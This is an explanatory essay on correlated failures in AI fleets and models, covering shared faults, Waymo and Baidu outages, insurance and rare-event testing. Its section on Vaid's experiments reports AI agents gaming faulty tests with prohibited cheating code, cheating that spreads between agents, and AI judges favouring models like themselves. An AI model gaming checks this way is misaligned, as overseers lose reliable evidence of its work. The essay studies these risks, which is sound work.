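Suppose a company runs 1,000 units, such as driverless cars, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, the company averages one failure a day. It has none on 37% of days, five or more on about one day in 270, and ten or more about once in 25,000 years. If the units instead share a fault that occurs on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but the company typically goes years without any and then all 1,000 units fail at once.

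The pairwise correlation r measures how far failures go together. It is 0 if two units fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For n units that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Each of the n units adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures, plus r × p(1 − p) for each of the n − 1 other units. The average number of failures is np whatever the value of r, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) grows quickly as r increases.

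| Correlation between units | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 |

Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by watching two units. If one fails, the chance that the other fails on the same day rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the two fail together about once in 250 years. But 1,000 units form almost 500,000 pairs, so the same correlation more than triples the standard deviation of the number of failures across the fleet.

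Correlation also undermines the rule of three. If the 1,000 units run for a year without a failure, an evaluator who assumes independence counts 365,000 clean unit-days and concludes that each unit's failure rate is probably below one in 120,000 per day. But if the units share the fault, the year provides only 365 independent observations, and units with a true rate of one in 1,000 per day have a 69% chance of a clean year.

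### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is one in which several units fail at once because they share a fault, an input or a dependency. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which divides each unit's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest occur independently. If a plant has two shutdown systems and needs only one of them to work, then

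chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands. If β is 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Adding a third copy barely helps, because no number of copies can bring the rate below β times the failure rate of a single system. The engineer gains more by lowering β, for instance by giving one system a different design and its own power supply.

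With the same β, the fleet of 1,000 units has an average of 0.9 independent failures a day, and all the units fail together about once in 27 years. When failures are rare, r is almost equal to β, so this fleet has a correlation of about 0.1. But the correlation does not determine how bad the worst day is. If instead a random group of 100 units failed together on one day in 100, and there were no other failures, the average would still be one failure a day and the correlation would still be about 0.1, but no day would have more than 100 failures. An assessor applying a limit on catastrophes therefore also needs to know how many units a shared cause can make fail at once.

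### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A company might try to lower β by using AI models from different developers. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

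When two models on the smaller leaderboard both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some agreement beyond random choice is to be expected, however, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

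When a company uses one model to check another, the checker can miss errors because both models get the same questions wrong and because they choose the same wrong answers. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of four-option questions, and the checker approves any answer that matches its own. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so the checker approves a wrong answer on 1.3% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the figure is 2.4%. If, in addition, the checker is wrong on half of the questions the first model misses, the figure rises to 6%.

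Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that captures both effects:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. In the worst case above, the two models agree on 76% of questions, compared with 65% by chance, so CAPA is about 0.31. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

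They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Employers who judge applicants alike can all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these may have been weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

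These studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions. Neither measured how often people choose the same wrong answers. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, found that language models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. But creative tasks have no wrong answers, so this is only indirect evidence about errors.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

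One agent's failure can also cause another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

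In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each member's work. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out. Engineers would call the sentence a common cause, because it gave every agent that read it the same incentive to cheat at the same time.

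Because cheating spreads, a team tends to end up with either almost all of its agents cheating or almost none. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record showed no accepted cheat, and 86% of the time when it showed one. If ten such agents start together and decide independently, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 61%. If the system accepts that cheat, most of the others will probably follow. An evaluator who tested the agents alone and multiplied 9% by ten would expect about one cheat per team.

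Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

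Warnings from honest agents worked better. They held cheating to 12% in the networks. In smaller teams, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

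Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not apply to other work. Vaid cites research which found that people also break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so. The experiments had no human teams, so they don't show whether cheating spreads faster among agents than among people.

### When a whole fleet stops

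On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

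Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times during San Francisco's December power outage, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Even if every stop was a failed attempt to cross a dark traffic signal, the cars crossed successfully more than four times in five. The failures caused damage because they happened together. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

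A support team that is large enough on an ordinary day can be far too small when every car needs help at once. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. If each car sent one question an hour and each answer took a minute, 14 employees could keep up, but Waymo would need 160 if each car sent a question every five minutes. Waymo would not tell the city how many remote staff it has per car.

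The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a center for the study of internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. A thousand stoppages at once can therefore do more than a thousand times the harm of one, so correlation can raise the average harm as well as the risk of extreme harm. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only crashes, so it leaves out the harm from these stoppages.

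Phil Koopman argued that, after this failure, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. Both spoke to Reuters, in a story Cyprus Mail published as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

In Wuhan, China, the shared cause was in the operator's own system. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu stopped in the middle of busy roads. Police blamed a "system failure" and said there were no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered an automatic safety response that stopped them where they were, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days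 later. The same article mentions several rear-end collisions and says Baidu had still not resumed service in the city.

Stopping may be sensible for one car that loses its connection, but it is dangerous when 100 cars do it on main roads. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. The failure therefore reached perhaps a tenth of the fleet. The simple beta-factor model would have overstated that share, because it assumes that a common cause disables every unit.

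### How insurers treat correlated losses

Insurance depends on claims being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, $20 million is enough in more than 99.8% of years. If all the customers use the same AI model and one fault in it causes every claim, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but as $10 billion in claims about once every 1,000 years. To cover those claims, it would need 500 times as much money in reserve.

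Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. The insurer Chubb also warns customers that AI may make losses more correlated, because errors repeat across transactions and many companies depend on the same suppliers.

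Many insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy language for much of the US market, released its first exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of these exclusions, which remove cover for different combinations of injury, property damage and advertising claims. Some insurers specifically exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover AI, but often with low limits, such as $500,000 under a policy that otherwise pays up to $5 million.

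Even if an insurance policy covers AI errors, the payout may depend on how the contract counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, note that losses from one systemic failure could count as one claim or many. If a faulty system costs 100 clients $1 million each, and the policy pays up to $5 million per claim with no overall limit, the insurer would owe $5 million for a single claim or about $100 million for 100 separate claims.

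Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is small compared with the liabilities that large AI developers could face. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a government backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses, modeled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents. Saini's (2026) *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, opposes broad AI exclusions because they could leave customers unsure what their policies cover.

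Insurers also worry about the rising number of lawsuits and about how courts will assign blame. Either worry would be a reason to withdraw cover even if AI systems failed independently, so the exclusions don't measure how correlated the failures are.

### Repairing every copy at once

A company can also repair a shared fault in every copy at once. Suppose a driving fault causes one death per 10 million miles. Over 200 million miles a year, roughly the distance Waymo now covers, it would cause 20 deaths a year. Human drivers with an equally dangerous habit would continue to cause deaths at that rate, because nobody could retrain them all. A company that found and fixed the fault in its software within three months would have about five deaths.

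This works best for faults that cause one failure at a time. If a fault stays hidden until it disables the whole fleet, repairing it prevents only the next disaster, which in the example of 1,000 units with one shared fault would be almost three years away on average. Staggering software updates would not have prevented the stoppages in San Francisco or Wuhan, where the cars depended on the same remote staff or servers.

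Waymo has made fleet-wide repairs several times. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 because some had failed to recognize construction zones and ramp closures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Another recall, of more than 3,000 cars, came after some drove into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The recall totals include every car that had the software, but far fewer cars made the mistakes.

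Waymo's construction-zone repair was incomplete. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, updated their software, and was about to return them by late July. Later, three Waymos entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and in early November another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway service in other states.

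The Burlingame case shows why failures in cars with the same software can't be treated as independent. If the software misreads that arrangement of cones, every car that arrives is likely to drive into the closure. If each car instead had an independent 1% chance of misreading it, three particular cars would all do so only one time in a million. The case also shows that an update can reach the whole fleet without removing the fault.

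Human workers also fail together. Doctors who trained from the same textbook may all give the same outdated treatment, a hospital's night staff are all tired at 4 a.m., and a sudden ice storm endangers every driver on the road. Butler and Finelli worried that separate teams of human programmers writing voting programs might make the same mistakes. A fair comparison therefore has to include the correlation between human failures, because setting it to zero would favor the humans. But the causes that people share often affect only one shift, hospital or region, while copies of one AI model may be running in thousands of companies on the same day.

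### When a person checks the AI

Many companies plan to catch AI errors by having a person review the work. If an AI system errs in 1% of cases and a reviewer typically misses 5% of errors, multiplying the two rates gives one missed error per 2,000 cases. That estimate holds only if the reviewer catches the AI's errors as often as other errors.

As with the program that blocked large payments, multiplying the AI's error rate by the share of errors the reviewer misses is valid only if the reviewer catches the AI's errors as reliably as others. If the cases that confuse the AI also confuse the reviewer, or if the reviewer trusts the AI's answer, the reviewer could miss a much larger share. If that share is 60%, one error gets through in every 167 cases, 12 times as many as multiplying gives.

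In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested how AI advice changes people's judgment. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

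Performance was higher when participants were more concerned about patients who had emergencies and less concerned about those who did not. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A decline of more than 100% means the nurses' judgment reversed. Suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern 4 points higher for emergency patients than for the others, on average. A 60% improvement widens that gap to 6.4 points. A 110% decline turns it into −0.4, so the nurse is slightly more worried about the patients who are in no danger.

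Without AI, the participants easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so the two seemed to complement each other. When they saw the AI's prediction, however, they often made the same mistakes it did. The highlighted data did little to prevent this, even when it did not support the prediction. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the effect of the notes.

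Most participants were undergraduates reviewing old cases with no patient at risk, so experienced nurses at a bedside might resist bad advice better. The researchers also chose cases to cover a range of AI performance, so the results show what happens when the advice is bad but not how often it is bad.

Joint Activity Testing, which Morey and colleagues developed from 2020 onward, is designed to show how people and an AI affect each other, which testing them separately can't do. An evaluator tests them together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reports the results for each group of cases separately. The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and most of their earlier tests had only 20 to 30 participants.

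Reporting the groups separately matters because a good average can hide the bad cases. Suppose the AI's advice is accurate in 95% of cases, where it improves nurses' performance by 60%, and misleading in the other 5%, where it worsens their performance by 110%. The average change is 0.95 × 60% − 0.05 × 110%, an improvement of about 52%. The average would stay positive until the AI misled nurses in more than a third of cases.

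The hidden cases can include most of the harm. Suppose a group of hospitals has 10,000 emergencies a year, and nurses without AI miss 4% of them, or 400. With AI, they miss 1% of the 9,500 that it reads correctly and half of the 500 that it misreads, or 345 in total. If all these misses were equally serious, someone comparing average harm would adopt the AI. But 250 of the 345 would be patients whom the AI misread, and if it tends to misread patients who deteriorate suddenly, more patients could die even though nurses miss fewer emergencies.

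Evidence from other clinical settings is more encouraging on average. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, although the teams rarely made full use of the strengths of both the clinicians and the AI. The Swedish mammography trial also favored AI support, but physicians in the NOHARM trial often left out the AI's good advice. People can therefore rely on AI too little in one task and too much in another.

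Adding reviewers helps only if the AI does not sway them all in the same direction. If three nurses each miss 5% of emergencies independently, all three miss the same patient once in 8,000 emergencies. If the same misleading AI prediction raises each nurse's chance of a miss to 50%, all three miss that patient one time in eight, even if their judgments are otherwise independent.

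## Test designs for failures too rare to count

Shared faults make counting even harder, because 1,000 copies that always fail together provide little more evidence than one copy. Evaluators who can't wait for a catastrophe can make the failure more common in a test and correct for the increase, extrapolate from milder events, or set up the dangerous situation on purpose. Some of these designs have measured rates as low as one in a billion, but each relies on an assumption that the test can't fully check.

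### Importance sampling

Suppose an AI system fails once in a million runs, and an evaluator simulates ordinary use and counts the failures. If the true rate is p and there are n runs, the count averages np and typically varies by about √(np), so

relative error ≈ √(np) / np = 1/√(np)

Estimating a failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes enough runs to expect 100 failures. If a system fails once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs, and the estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. For a system that works 99.999% of the time, the same precision takes 10 million runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of runs needed for precise estimates of such rates prohibitive.

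Importance sampling can reduce the number enormously. The evaluator draws scenarios from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum of h(x) × f(x)/g(x) over all n runs

Here f(x) is the probability of scenario x in ordinary use, g(x) is its probability in the test, and h(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose the test makes every failing scenario 100,000 times as likely, so one run in ten fails. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A test of 1,000 runs would produce about 100 failures, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. The error is again about 10%, but the test needs 1,000 runs instead of 100 million.

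The method works badly when the altered test doesn't make every kind of failure more common. Suppose the system has a second fault, which the test leaves at its normal rate of one failure per million runs. The true failure rate is now two in a million. In 999 of 1,000 such tests, the second fault never appears, and the estimate stays near one in a million with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the remaining test, it appears once with its full weight of 1, and the estimate is about one in 1,000, or 500 times the true rate. As in the payments trial, the average over all possible tests is right, but most single tests give an estimate that is too low.

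Researchers testing self-driving cars adopted the method early. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a complete driving system on a highway and estimated its accident rate 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation could. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous maneuvers at critical moments. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated traffic. Both studies depend on a model of how people ordinarily drive, because f(x) comes from it. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, each resulting crash gets half the weight it should.

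Language models avoid this difficulty when the query is fixed, because the model gives the exact probability of every response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on 313 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave an unacceptable answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once with its most likely response, but it gave at least one unacceptable answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. By sampling from an altered copy of each model that gave unacceptable answers more often, they got similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses.

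The agreement is less informative for the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses, a reference sample of 10,000 contains one such failure on average, and Angell and colleagues left out queries whose reference sample contained none. The method also requires the model's weights and a judge (here another language model) that can recognize a failure.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested the method on much rarer events. They used more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate separately, such as the appearance of particular words or word fragments, some as rare as one in a billion. For the word events rarer than one in 10 million, their version was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per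 estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million.

Both models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Long responses are harder because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios at each word fragment. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 200 fragments, the weight changes by a factor of about 190 million. A few responses can then dominate the estimate, just as a few losses dominate a heavy-tailed average.

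*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post, estimates failure rates by extrapolating from mixtures of models instead of reweighting individual responses. A commenter described how this could produce an underestimate. Suppose that when the model under test insults people, it usually uses one word, while the misbehaving model mixed into it prefers another. As the mixture changes, the evaluator sees only the second word become more common and extrapolates its trend back to the original model. The estimated rate of insults could then be one in a million even though the original model uses the first word much more often than that.

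### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. An evaluator scores how close each run comes to failure and keeps the closest tenth. New runs then start from those, and the evaluator again keeps the closest tenth. If failure lies six such stages away, its probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million

With 1,000 runs per stage, each factor has an error of about 9.5%, and the six errors combine to about 23% if they are independent. Cutting the total error to 10% takes about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 altogether.

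The method needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to failure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied excessively long responses, so they could simply measure length. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. The method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so they could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they used a model to generate the prompts, and the estimated probabilities depended on which model generated them. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

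A database deletion comes without such gradual warning, so researchers have looked for signals inside the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use these signals to judge which partly written responses are likely to end in failure, and devote more of their samples to those. They found this more efficient and reliable than plain sampling, and it works without altering the model.

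Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal states of models with one, two and four layers. The outputs they studied had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, and so returned an estimate of zero. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat the best existing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. The existing method tended to overestimate, and could do better when underestimates counted much more. An evaluator checking that the rate of catastrophes is below a limit might reasonably choose it for that reason.

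### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as another aircraft's turns or errors in a sensor reading. It earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances:

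maximize log P(disturbance 1) + log P(disturbance 2) + …, subject to reaching a failure

The penalty steers the search away from implausible scenarios, such as ten instruments failing in the same second. Engineers get a sequence of events to study and fix, often after far fewer simulations than random testing would take.

The result is a scenario, which doesn't show how often the system fails. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a billion, it may be the only one, or there may be a million similar sequences that together would cause a failure once in 1,000 runs. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the sequences that cause failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* made this point in 2024 and argued for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding the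 inputs that cause it.

Pan and colleagues suggest accelerated testing for AI systems, which means stressing them with reworded questions, injected errors or heavier workloads, much as engineers run a motor hot to wear it out sooner. The failures show where a system is weak. But estimating the failure rate in normal use from them requires a model of how stress affects failure, and no established model exists for AI agents.

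### Extrapolating from near misses

A near miss is an event that comes measurably close to causing harm, such as two cars crossing the same spot half a second apart. Near misses happen much more often than crashes. Researchers can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, to estimate the frequency of crashes from near misses.

An analyst chooses a threshold for what counts as close and records how far each near miss goes beyond it. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

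P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger ones become rarer. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with a tail index of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, the excesses have an upper limit.

Suppose a camera at an intersection records every pair of cars that cross the same spot less than 1.5 seconds apart. The excess is how far the gap falls below 1.5 seconds, so a crash, which has a gap of zero, has an excess of 1.5 seconds. If a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the excesses has scale σ = 0.2 seconds, small changes in its shape parameter ξ greatly change the estimated probability of a crash.

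| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crashes per 10,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 0 | about 1 in 1,800 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 270 | 37 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not distinguish between these rows. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 near misses.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, compared such estimates with real crashes. They estimated the number of right-angle crashes at intersections with traffic lights from observations of how closely cars missed one another. At 7 of 12 intersections, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from past crash records. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding because intervals based on a few crashes are wide. The estimates also varied a great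 deal because the observation periods were short, and they concluded that three to six weeks of observation might be necessary.

The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses, but the two can have different causes. A driver who sees the other car but brakes late may have many near misses and few crashes, while one who never looks may crash without having had a near miss. Milder events can also be a poor guide with language models, since Wang tried to predict their grave errors from their small ones and failed.

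The mix of events can also differ between people and AI. According to Waymo, rear-end collisions make up 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes, or 48%. They would make up only about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. A single curve fitted to all of Waymo's minor crashes would mostly describe rear-end collisions and could be of little use for studying head-on ones. Analysts should fit each type separately, though this leaves fewer events for each curve. Cameras can record near misses by both human drivers and driverless cars, so this design is one of the few that can put both on the same scale.

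### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A chatbot's answer is usually either acceptable or not, so it has no obvious equivalent of a near miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, created one by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. A query that produces an unacceptable answer once in 10,000 attempts comes closer to failure than one that does so once in a billion, even if neither fails during the test. The forecast has five steps:

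1. Draw m queries at random from the kind of traffic the model will receive.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the response shows the unwanted behavior. The direct way is to sample many responses and count.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
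5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The maximum of many random quantities often approaches a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential, so plotting log S against the score gives a straight line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies log p by the same fraction.

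Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the highest failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in 100,000. The tenth-highest is roughly the highest we would expect from only 100 queries. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries therefore raises the base-10 logarithm of the highest probability from −5 to −3, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies that logarithm by 0.6.

| Number of queries | Highest failure probability of any query | Basis |
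|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 63 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 12 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 4 | forecast |

An ordinary test that sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures. But according to the forecast, a million queries would probably include one that produces a failure about a quarter of the time.

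Even when the worst query is very unlikely to fail, a large number of queries can make at least one failure likely. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance that any response fails, and the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level.

Tests of the method on Anthropic's Claude models used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. In a safety test, overestimating risk is better than underestimating it. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

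Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the model's probability of giving one specified answer instead of sampling responses repeatedly. This takes little compute but ignores every other wording of the same answer. A smaller experiment did use repeated sampling, with 10,000 queries and usually 100 responses to each. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would fail in more than half of its responses. The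 study's longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, still far fewer than a service that answers billions of queries would handle.

### Why the forecasts can come out too low

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that the line stays straight. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions fail. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast tends to be too low. It can also be far too low when real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks. On real user prompts that contained toxic language, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 later ones, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

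More sophisticated curve fitting can't forecast rare failures if common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that their worst failures would be easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, a dangerous type of prompt made up 0.32% of all prompts and was usually missing from the test set of 44 prompts. The training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer.

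A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguard that kept training from raising the risk, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

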